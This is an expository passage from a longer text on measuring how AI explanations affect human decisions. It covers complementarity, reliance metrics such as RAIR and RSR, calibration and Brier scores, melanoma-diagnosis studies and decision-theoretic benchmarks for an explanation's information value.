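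Poor explanations could have been the reason, so some participants saw adaptive explanations written by a person. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked the most convincing phrase for each answer. For the LSAT questions, no automatic method gave reasonable results, so a person wrote every explanation, adapting them from a test-preparation book and adding supporting arguments for the wrong options. The handwritten explanations did not make people significantly more accurate on any of the three tasks either, but more people rated the AI's assistance useful when they saw them. On the beer reviews, 70% did, compared with 57% of those who saw only advice and confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% on the book reviews, and 63% and 45% on the LSAT questions. The researchers had not planned to analyze these ratings and did not test the differences for significance.

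### Is matched accuracy artificial?

One objection to testing an AI that is only as accurate as its users is that nobody chooses an AI for that reason. Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's by selecting cases, and they left out ambiguous reviews. In practice an AI may be much more accurate than the people it advises, as with the hotel reviews. A hospital that must keep doctors involved could then reasonably want an explanation that makes them defer to the AI.

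Bansal and colleagues chose to study people and an AI of equal accuracy because blindly following the AI gains nothing in that case. By the formula above, following the AI at random on an extra fifth of the beer reviews would raise accuracy by less than half a point. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy substantially only by helping people tell right advice from wrong, which is what advocates of explanations promise. Bansal and colleagues also argue that an explanation with no value under these conditions is even less likely to produce complementarity when either the person or the AI is much more accurate than the other. That is plausible, but such an explanation could still be useful to a weaker decision-maker who needs persuading to follow the AI. The experiment tests only whether explanations help people find the AI's errors.

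A better criticism is that it matters whether the person and the AI fail on different cases, not whether their average accuracies match. At 82% and 84% accuracy on 50 beer reviews, the person gets nine wrong and the AI eight. If they never err on the same review, someone who always knew which of them to believe would get all 50 right. If the AI's eight errors are all among the person's nine, that someone would get only 42 right, the same as the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues found that the errors of people and AI overlapped more on the book reviews than on the other tasks. Seeing the AI's advice with its confidence improved on unaided accuracy by only 2.2% in relative terms on the book reviews, compared with 20.1% on the LSAT questions.

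Other experiments confirm that similar accuracy isn't enough for people with AI help to beat the AI. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) used tasks with accuracy gaps between people and AI similar to those in Bansal's experiment, but people with AI help still did worse than the AI on cases resembling its training data. In the study by Alufaisan and colleagues, only 14 of the 200 people with AI help beat the AI on their own set of cases. Thirteen of them were on the reoffending task, where the AI's lead was small, and only three of those thirteen had explanations. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people with AI help usually outperformed people alone, but on average did not outperform whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone.

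### When beating the AI alone is the wrong standard

The case for complementarity is economic. If the AI alone would do better, adding a person costs money and makes the results worse. This assumes that the AI can be used alone, but legal and ethical reasons can rule out full automation, as Bansal and colleagues note. If a judge must decide on bail, the useful comparisons are with the judge unaided and the judge with plain advice. If the judge's accuracy matched the figures from the income task, 73% with AI help would be a clear improvement on 65% without it, and the gap between 73% and the AI's 75% would only measure the accuracy lost by requiring a human decision.

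A legal requirement for independent human judgement also gives a reason to distrust joint accuracy. If the AI is better than the judge, an explanation that reassures the judge enough to accept all of its advice will raise accuracy but remove the independent judgement the law was meant to secure. Bansal and colleagues call this "ethically fraught". An evaluation for such a setting has to report separately what people do when the advice is wrong, even if overall accuracy has improved.

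Accuracy is also a poor standard when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that half of 100 patients are ill. The AI alone misses 10 of the ill patients and gives false alarms for 10 of the healthy ones, so its accuracy is 80%. A doctor using the AI misses 2 and gives 20 false alarms, for an accuracy of 78%. But if a missed illness does ten times the harm of a false alarm, the doctor reduces the total harm from 110 units to 40. Ferrario and colleagues' formal definition allows L to measure harm instead of counting errors, but then someone has to state before the experiment how much harm each kind of error does.

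Researchers who can't agree on costs can at least report the two kinds of error separately. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present, some without AI, some with a recommendation and some with a recommendation and an explanation. The researchers measured how well people distinguished the two kinds of case and, separately, how ready they were to answer "present". For the second they used the *decision criterion*,

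c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of "present" cases that people identify, F is the share of "absent" cases that they wrongly call present, and Z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. In the medical example, c is 0 for the AI and about −0.75 for the doctor, who is readier to call a patient ill.

Complementarity is also only a relative standard. A person who is right 52% of the time and an AI that is right 53% of the time achieve it by reaching 54% together, an accuracy that would be useless for most purposes. If the AI never errs, nobody can achieve it, however sensibly they use the advice. Ferrario and colleagues add that the definition leaves out the size of the gain and the effort behind it, so one extra correct decision in a thousand counts as complementarity even if each decision takes twice as long. They propose treating complementarity as one piece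 of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside checks such as whether the gain lasts after an update to the AI and whether it holds for every group of people the decisions affect.

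## How are reliance and confidence measured, and when is reliance appropriate?

In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, gains and losses cancelled out, so joint accuracy alone would not have shown them. To see them, researchers measure reliance, which is how people used the AI's advice to reach their final answers.

### One hundred decisions

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions. They answer each case alone, then see the AI's advice and may change their answer. The person's first answer and the AI's advice are both right on 56 cases, only the AI is right on 24, only the person is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. People alone therefore score 70% and the AI 80%. People keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, so the advice can change their answers only in the 38 cases where they and the AI disagree. One group sees the advice by itself, and another sees it with an explanation.

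| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases without explanations | Cases with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

Both groups get 78 cases right. The people with explanations accepted six more pieces of good advice and six more pieces of bad advice. The usual measures of reliance give these results:

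| Measure | Calculation | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the advice, out of all cases | 78% | 90% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer, out of initial disagreements | 42% | 74% |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice followed, out of all wrong advice | 50% | 80% |
| Underreliance | Right advice rejected, out of all right advice | 15% | 7.5% |
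| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Cases that end right, out of those where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Cases that end right, out of those where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The agreement and switch rates measure how much people followed the AI, but not whether they were right to. RAIR and RSR separate good advice from bad. They come from a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces that paper's case-by-case definitions. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The reason, given in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is that agreement is not a clear sign of reliance, since someone who ignored the advice would have given the same answer. RAIR and RSR also require a record of the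 person's first answer, which only a sequential protocol provides.

Not all papers define these measures as the table does. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide overreliance and underreliance by the number of initial disagreements, and count overreliance only when people change a right answer to a wrong one. By that definition, overreliance in the example is 11% without explanations and 26% with them, instead of 50% and 80%. Anyone comparing overreliance figures from two papers has to check the denominators.

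Numerical estimates need another measure, because people can follow advice part of the way. The *weight of advice* is the distance a person moves towards the AI's estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and their first one. Someone who prices an apartment at $300,000, sees the AI's estimate of $400,000 and settles on $350,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

Real experiments have produced patterns like the one in the example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher when explanations included similar examples than when they showed only features (confidence interval 0.3% to 32.9%). RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation (confidence interval 1.0% to 24.6%). Both intervals are wide, so the size of each effect is very uncertain, and the two comparisons have different baselines. Rogha reports that Schemmer and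 colleagues' own experiment also found that explanations affected RAIR, but found no significant effect on RSR.

Like joint accuracy, a single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. According to the paper, the higher score is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

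*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a ratio that comes closer to measuring this ability. It divides the rate at which people take up right advice by the rate at which they take up wrong advice. In the example, the ratio falls from 1.75 (0.50 ÷ 0.29) to 1.05 (0.75 ÷ 0.71) with explanations, meaning that people who disagreed with the AI were almost as likely to take up its advice when it was wrong as when it was right. However, the ratio can be high even for someone who rejects most right advice. Someone who takes up 10% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice scores 10, so it makes sense to report both rates alongside the ratio.

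### Why the AI's accuracy matters

The two groups in the example tie only because the AI is right 80% of the time. To see why, let p be the AI's accuracy. On that share of the cases the advice is right, and people end up right unless they reject it. On the remaining share, 1 − p, the advice is wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one must choose the right one. Adding the two parts gives

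joint accuracy = p(1 − underreliance) + (1 − p)(1 − overreliance)

For the group without explanations this is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.78. For the group with explanations it is 0.80 × 0.925 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.78. Now keep the rates of overreliance and underreliance fixed and change only the AI's accuracy:

| AI accuracy | Joint accuracy without explanations | Joint accuracy with explanations |
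|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 89% |
| 80% | 78% | 78% |
| 50% | 68% | 56% |

The explanation lowered underreliance by 7.5 points and raised overreliance by 30 points, four times as much. It therefore improves joint accuracy only if the AI is right more than four times as often as it is wrong, which means its accuracy must be above 80%.

This affects how well an experimental result applies in a workplace. Researchers often choose cases where the AI errs more than usual, as Zhang and colleagues did in their income task, because they would otherwise see too few errors to study. An explanation that lowers joint accuracy on these cases might raise it in ordinary use. If researchers report overreliance and underreliance separately, readers can recalculate joint accuracy for the AI they have.

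The recalculation is only a first approximation, because people adjust to the AI they work with. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people tended to overrely on a highly skilled AI and underrely on a less skilled one. Users of an AI that was right only half the time would probably learn to reject more of its advice. The formula also overstates joint accuracy when there are more than two possible answers, because someone who correctly rejects "western grebe" may still pick the wrong bird.

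### When is reliance appropriate?

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of judging whether reliance is appropriate. Ten experiments used what they call the *traditional* view, which is based only on the advice and the person's final answer. Under this view, reliance is appropriate if the person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. Another ten used the *appropriateness* view, which also includes the person's first answer and leads to RAIR and RSR. The remaining two used the *dominance* view, which is based on whether the AI's influence made the person's decision better or worse.

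The views differ on how to classify a case in which the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer are all wrong. Under the traditional view, this is overreliance, because the person gave the AI's wrong answer. The appropriateness view excludes it, and the dominance view labels it "detrimental reliance". The example has six such cases. People without explanations followed wrong advice 50% of the time if these cases are counted and 29% of the time if they are not.

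A measure of the AI's influence can reasonably leave out cases where the AI agrees with a person's wrong initial answer, since the person would have been wrong anyway. But it seems better to count these cases when judging the whole system, because the AI's agreement may have reassured the person and ended their search for the right answer. A measure that starts from disagreements can't detect that effect. The terminology can also mislead. When a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, the dominance view calls this "beneficial over-reliance", while the traditional view calls it appropriate.

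The word "appropriate" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to people's judgement or to their results. Schemmer and colleagues, as quoted by Raees and Papangelis, define it in terms of judgement, as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Rogha reports that Schemmer and colleagues also treat a pair of RSR and RAIR values as appropriate if it leads to complementarity, which concerns results. Neither group in the example meets this second standard, because both score 78% and the AI alone scores 80%. People who kept 10 of their 14 right answers would have to follow more than 14 of the 24 pieces of correct advice, a RAIR above 0.58, to beat the AI.

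Reliance can be appropriate under one meaning but not the other. Someone who accepts everything from an AI that is 95% accurate will be right 95% of the time without exercising any judgement. Raees and Papangelis do not consider this appropriate, because the person is merely complying. Whether compliance is acceptable depends on why a person is involved, as with the judge who must decide on bail.

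All three views also depend on hindsight. A person who sees no sign of an error is sensible to follow an AI that has nearly always been right, but the traditional view counts this as overreliance if the advice is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) responds to problems of this kind by evaluating reliance through the payoffs of people's decisions instead of how often they accept advice.

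### How much people follow and how well they choose

Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of reliance from its quality without knowing anyone's first answer. Quantity is the agreement rate, which they call *adherence*. Quality depends on which recommendations people reject. Each level of adherence limits which joint accuracies are possible.

In the example, the AI is wrong on 20 of the 100 cases. People without explanations reject its advice 22 times. At best, these rejections would include all 20 errors and 2 pieces of correct advice, for an accuracy of 98%. At worst, all 22 would fall on correct advice, for an accuracy of 58%. People with explanations reject the advice 10 times, so they can catch at most half of the errors, and their accuracy is between 70% and 90%.

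Schoeffer and colleagues define the quality of reliance, Q, as the position of the actual accuracy within this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top:

- without explanations, Q = (78 − 58) ÷ (98 − 58) = 0.50
- with explanations, Q = (78 − 70) ÷ (90 − 70) = 0.40

So explanations raised the quantity of reliance from 78% to 90% and lowered its quality. Another way to see the loss is to ask how people would have done if they had rejected the same number of recommendations at random. With adherence A and AI accuracy p, the expected result is

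A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

Random rejection would give about 67% without explanations and 74% with them. The actual 78% in both groups is therefore 11 points better than random rejection without explanations, but only 4 points better with them.

Schoeffer and colleagues applied the method to published experiments and released a free tool for it. In one task from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, the AI was right about 67% of the time, but people who saw static explanations accepted 86% of its advice. Of every 100 recommendations, they rejected about 10 right ones and 4 wrong ones, roughly the same mix as if they had rejected recommendations at random.

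In an earlier experiment by Schoeffer's group, the AI was right 57.1% of the time and people without explanations accepted 59.6% of its advice. Explanations that highlighted relevant features raised acceptance to 61.0%, and those that highlighted features linked to gender lowered it to 56.5%. Quality changed little, from 0.53 without explanations to 0.50 and 0.52 with them. The content of an explanation can thus affect how much advice people accept without helping them choose which advice to accept.

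The AI's accuracy is part of the formula for Q and affects the score that people would get by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues nevertheless recommend Q for comparing experiments because, they say, the AI's accuracy does not influence it. Random rejection would give a Q of about 0.33 in the first of these experiments and 0.43 in the second, so part of the gap between their scores does not reflect people's judgement. Reporting the chance value next to Q would help.

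They use "overreliance" in yet another sense, to mean adherence higher than the AI's accuracy. By that standard, the people without explanations in the example slightly *underrely*, because they accept 78% of the advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, even though they accept half of its wrong advice.

The same calculations show that luck can easily be mistaken for good judgement in a small sample. Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person follows its advice on 7 cases chosen at random. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that this person has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

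### Trust in the system and confidence in an answer

Unlike reliance, trust is an attitude towards the AI system as a whole. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that neither requires the other. A doctor short of time may follow the advice of a system she distrusts, and a doctor who trusts the system may still reject its advice when she is sure of her own diagnosis.

Self-reported and observed reliance are related, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who reported more reliance also used the AI's explanations somewhat more in their decisions, whereas those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance.

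Confidence in one's own answer concerns a single decision and can rise while trust in the system stays the same, for instance when the AI confirms what the person already thought. Researchers should therefore ask "How sure are you of your answer?" separately from "How much do you trust this system?" Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured this kind of confidence.

### Calibration

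The simplest way to measure confidence is a rating scale, for example from 1 to 10. Researchers can use it to compare groups, but they can't check whether a rating of 8 is too high. They can check for overconfidence if people instead state the probability that their answer is right. A person is well *calibrated* if, for example, the answers they give with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

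*Knowing About Knowing* uses a rougher check, subtracting the number of answers people got right from the number they thought they got right. Someone who thinks they got 8 out of 10 right but got 6 has overestimated by 2. This is easy to collect, but it does not show whether people knew which of their answers were doubtful.

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes every answer into account. Let f be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let o be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of (f − o)² over all the answers, and lower is better. Suppose three people each get 7 of 10 answers right:

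| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 | 0.21 |
| 90% on every answer | (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 | 0.25 |
| 90% on the right answers, 50% on the wrong ones | (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.5²) ÷ 10 | 0.08 |

The person who always states 70% is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't show which answers to check. The person who always states 90% is overconfident and scores no better than someone who always states 50%. The person with the lowest score is the most useful to work with, because a colleague would know to recheck the three doubtful answers.

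An explanation does harm if it raises people's confidence from 70% to 90% and they still get 7 out of 10 decisions right, because confidence affects what people do next. A doctor who is 70% sure that a mole is harmless may order a biopsy or ask a colleague, but at 90% she may send the patient home. The explanation has then removed a safeguard without preventing any errors. Higher confidence can help people who are underconfident, however. Someone who is right 70% of the time but only 50% sure may waste time and money on second opinions. Researchers therefore need to know how well calibrated people were before they saw the explanation.

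It also matters which answers people became more confident about. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews research on AI advice, participants in some conditions of *To Rely or Not to Rely?* grew more confident after using the advice badly. Extra doubt would have been most useful on those decisions.

### Confidence without accuracy in skin cancer diagnosis

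Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, measured accuracy, confidence and trust in the same experiment. They asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in magnified photographs. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists look for, such as black dots at the edge of the mole, and outlined them on the photograph. The AI diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features.

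| | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless moles. Clinicians working without AI scored 66.2%, so the advice clearly helped, but the further gain with explanations could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). The small rise in overall agreement was statistically significant, but the larger rise in agreement with wrong advice was not, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9.

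If the AI was right on about 81% of the photographs, as it was in testing, the accuracy formula and these agreement rates give a rough estimate that underreliance fell from about 20% to 18% while overreliance rose from 63% to 68%. The small improvement on the many photographs the AI diagnosed correctly would then slightly outweigh the larger decline on the few it got wrong. The confidence interval is too wide to establish that overreliance rose, but these figures provide no evidence that explanations helped clinicians catch the AI's errors.

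Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by 17.52%. These percentages make the changes look larger than they were. The average scores in the paper imply that confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust, on a scale that ended at 10, from about 6.7 to 7.0, or roughly 3.5% each. The published percentages appear to be averages of the relative change for each photograph, which give increases more weight than equal decreases. A clinician who goes from 4 to 8 on one photograph and from 8 to 4 on another has changed by +100% and −50%, an average of +25%, although the mean score is the same.

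The average ratings don't show whether this extra confidence was harmful. The clinicians may have been underconfident before, and the mean could have risen because they became more confident in right diagnoses, wrong ones or both. The explanations may not account for the whole increase, because the final phase also introduced a display of the AI's certainty. Clinicians were slightly more confident in their own diagnoses when the AI was more certain (7.82 against 7.69), but their trust in the AI was almost the same either way (6.95 and 6.96).

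Clinicians' trust depended much more on whether the AI agreed with them. It averaged 7.55 when they and the AI gave the same diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not. A trust rating collected after each case therefore partly reflects agreement.

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find higher accuracy with explanations. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 photographs with an improved version of the system. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). The gain was less than half a photograph per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

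Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from 2024. The new AI was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most certain of, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. But the dermatologists saw the same photographs in both phases, always first without explanations, so some of the gain may have come from practice or a second look. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors seldom remember medical images, though the evidence they cite is from radiology. Because they did not collect confidence ratings, it is unknown whether the dermatologists' confidence rose with their accuracy.

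Eye tracking showed that, with explanations, dermatologists' gaze rested on an average of 22.7 points per case when they disagreed with the AI and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2. Difficult photographs may cause both disagreement and longer inspection, so the disagreement itself may not have made dermatologists look harder. Still, the pattern suggests that errors the doctor and the AI share, which RAIR and RSR leave out, get less scrutiny than errors they disagree about.

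## How much could an explanation improve a decision at best?

In the example of 100 decisions, people got 78 right with or without explanations. The explanations may have contained nothing that separated right advice from wrong, in which case no training or screen redesign would have helped, or they may have contained a useful warning that people missed. To find out which, researchers need to estimate the best anyone could have done with the same information.

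### An ideal decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* proposes making this estimate by comparing people with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the person's answer, the AI's advice and any other available information, then submits either the person's answer or the AI's. She reasons without mistakes and knows how often each pattern of evidence goes with each outcome, but she does not know the right answer to the particular case. She is therefore sometimes wrong too, and the comparison does not rely on hindsight.

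If she knows only the two answers, her best policy in the example is to follow the AI every time, because it is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. That gives 80 correct decisions. Suppose the explanation looks flawed in 10 of the 14 disagreements where the AI is wrong and in 4 of the 24 where it is right. It might, for example, cite a red eye when the bird's head is hidden.

| Explanation | AI right | Person right | Best choice | Correct decisions |
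|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks flawed | 4 | 10 | Keep the person's answer | 10 |
| Looks sound | 20 | 4 | Follow the AI | 20 |

Adding the 56 cases that the person and the AI both get right brings her total to 86.

In this framework, the *rational baseline* is 80, the best result from always following the AI or always following the person. The *rational benchmark* is 86, the best result from choosing between them case by case. An explanation that looks sound or flawed in this pattern could therefore improve the result by up to 6 points, but people gained none of them.

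To see why, the framework asks how the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to accept advice as often as people did. People with explanations accepted it in 28 of the 38 disagreements. At that rate she would accept all 24 recommendations whose explanations look sound and 4 of the 14 that look flawed. On average, the AI would be right on 1.14 of those 4, and the person on 7.14 of the other 10. Her score would be

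56 + 20 + 1.14 + 7.14 ≈ 84.3

The shortfall of 8 points between 86 and 78 then splits into two parts:

- *reliance loss*, from accepting advice too often or too rarely: 86 − 84.3 = 1.7 points
- *discrimination loss*, from accepting it on the wrong cases: 84.3 − 78 = 6.3 points

The published measures divide both losses by the 6 points available, which gives 0.29 and 1.05. These two values add up to more than 1 because people scored below the baseline of 80.

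### The law-school questions again

The framework's creators applied it to the LSAT questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In every condition, people beat the rational baseline but closed only a small part of the gap between it and the benchmark. They accepted advice more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, which caused only a small loss. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

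Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed because people relied on the AI too much. In both accounts people accepted wrong advice, but the remedies differ. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy might correct how often they accept its advice. It would not help them choose which advice to accept, which requires information that differs from case to case.

The method is somewhat biased toward finding discrimination loss. Reliance loss includes only the damage that remains when the ideal decision-maker places her surplus acceptances where they do least harm, and everything else counts as discrimination loss. The main analysis also treated the collected answers as the complete distribution of cases. There were only 20 questions, and the formal description lists the question itself among the signals, so an ideal decision-maker who had learned this distribution would in effect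 have the answer key. In a second analysis, which grouped similar signals to prevent this, discrimination loss was still the larger of the two, so this ranking is better established than the exact size of the loss.

The same method gave a different result for an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people. The benchmark was barely higher than the score of the AI alone, because people's own answers added almost nothing to the AI's. Better use of the explanations could have brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but hardly past it.

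### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

In the bird example, the ideal decision-maker saw two answers and an explanation, but not the photograph. Once she can also study the photograph, the explanation loses its value to her. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for any explanation computed from the input and the AI's answer. Let X be the input, Ŷ the AI's answer and Z the explanation, and let R be the best expected score with the information in brackets. Then

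R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation is redundant because she could compute it herself from the input and the answer, so she could already follow any policy that uses it. If she has all the model's inputs, the AI's advice is redundant for the same reason. The proof assumes that she knows how every possible photograph relates to the species it shows, which no person or model does. It also assumes that she sees all the inputs. A chart showing a laboratory result that only the model had received would give her new information.

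Guo and colleagues conclude that offering people an explanation "assumes irrationality", but their sense of irrationality includes ordinary limits of time and attention. Someone who could multiply instantly would learn nothing from being told the product of two long numbers, but most people would want a calculator. Similarly, someone who only glances at a photograph may find a box around a bird's beak quicker to use than the whole image. Someone who knows birds well but decides hastily can check whether the highlighted parts are the ones they would have used, to judge whether the advice is likely to be right.

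An explanation of this kind can't help a person who knows nothing about the birds or the AI's record, because they have no basis for judging the explanation. That person needs a direct statement about the outcome, such as the probability that the AI is right.

Extra information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, who can ignore it, but it can hurt people. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who treats the AI's advice as independent of their own evidence when the two overlap. For example, a doctor who has read a test result and doesn't realize that the AI used it too counts it twice. In the model, a weak AI makes such a person's decisions worse when the overlap is moderate, even though its advice is informative. When the overlap is high, having the person decide with the AI's advice is never the best option. The person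 should decide alone if the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone if it is strong. An explanation that listed the AI's evidence might expose the overlap.

### Three values of an explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* uses the ideal decision-maker to define what an explanation is worth before and after people use it.

| Value | Calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | Best score with the full case, minus best score knowing only how common each outcome is | Cases with known outcomes |
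| Human-complementary | Best score with the full case, minus best score knowing only what people decided without the explanation | Human decisions on those cases as well |
| Behavioural | People's average score with the explanation, minus their average score without it | An experiment that assigns explanations at random |

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given task, since it measures how much anyone could gain from understanding the cases better. If it is small, the task is a poor test of explanations. To compare particular methods, Guo and colleagues calculate how much the ideal decision-maker gains when she sees the explanation in addition to people's decisions, but not the case itself. This gain is R(A, Z) − R(A), where A stands for those decisions. The 6 points between 80 and 86 in the example are such a gain. An explanation with a gain near zero adds little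 information that people have not already used, so it can help only by drawing their attention to evidence in the case.

These values are hard to estimate when the input is an image or text. Every photograph is unique, so a calculation based on the raw data would match each one with its known outcome and appear to score perfectly. The researchers therefore group similar inputs into clusters, use half of the data to learn how common each outcome is in each cluster, and test the resulting decisions on the other half. They choose the number of clusters that gives the highest score while keeping the gap between the two halves' scores below a small limit.

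Clustering makes the benchmark a less reliable upper limit. A person who reads the full review may notice something that the cluster has averaged away, and could then beat the benchmark. Guo and colleagues recommend that experiments show participants the clustered inputs, but this would make many real tasks unrecognizable. In the experiments they reanalysed, people had read the original reviews.

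### What the calculations found

For the beer and book reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already contained. The only exception was the highlighting of evidence for the recommended answer on book reviews. The behavioural values were just as small, ranging from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this failure. If so, the null result on the reviews reflects a lack of new information in the explanations. The LSAT finding, however, shows only that people could have chosen better between their own answers and the AI's, not that the explanations contained the information they needed to do so.

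Explanations with low information value don't always have small effects, as the fake hotel reviews show. Heatmaps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with the AI's prediction alone, and similar examples raised it by 8. Heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7, with a confidence interval from 3 to 10. Random highlighting can't show which words the model used, so it probably raised accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often.

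The researchers also applied the method without an experiment on people. In one demonstration, the decision was whether to order a biopsy after seeing a chest X-ray, and the researchers inferred doctors' choices from written radiology reports. The X-rays contained a good deal of information that those choices did not reflect, but LIME, SHAP and example-based explanations conveyed little of it by themselves. In another, a language model simulated an auditor deciding whether a second model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described up to five patterns of activity inside the audited model. The information that these descriptions conveyed by themselves stopped increasing after three patterns, but the simulated auditor's performance kept improving, from no gain with one pattern to a gain of four percentage points with five. Testing whether human auditors would behave similarly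 would require an experiment with them.

### Designing explanations for what people miss

The calculations can also guide the design of an explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) modified SHAP for this purpose in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (which also appeared as *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making*). Their version, ILIV-SHAP, shows how much each input feature contributes to the information that the AI's prediction adds to people's own judgements, rather than to the prediction itself.

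In one experiment, 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers disguised two, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six features and another used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw SHAP values, and others saw SHAP values with highlighting on the features where the AI had the most to add.

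| Explanation, with the six-feature AI | Reduction in average error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP with highlighting | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

Highlighting improved estimates by about one percentage point over no explanation, or $2,000 on a $200,000 house, while SHAP alone did not improve them. With the four-feature AI, the highlighted version reduced error by 5.31 points, less than the average of 5.96 across all groups that used that AI. These results support the idea that an explanation has to point to information people lack. But the researchers created this gap in knowledge by disguising two features, and they needed a separate set of human estimates to compute the highlighting. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

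In a reanalysis of deepfake detection, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information about whether a video was fake, people's own judgements 15%, and the judgements of people who had seen the AI's prediction 30%. People underused flickering faces as a clue more than the AI did, so an explanation that pointed out the flicker might help them. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends this idea by training language models to find and explain useful signals in text that existing decisions have missed.

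### What the benchmark assumes

Any such benchmark needs a payoff function. One point per right answer works for an admission test, but the biopsy demonstration assigned 1 point to a biopsy that found disease, 0 to an unnecessary one and 0.5 to doing nothing. With these payoffs, a doctor should order a biopsy when the chance of disease exceeds 50%. If missing a disease is worse than these payoffs imply, the threshold might be 10%, and a different explanation might be the most valuable. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold and reporting the worst case. But someone still has to decide which thresholds are realistic, because at a threshold close to zero the doctor orders a biopsy whatever the evidence, and information barely improves the payoff.

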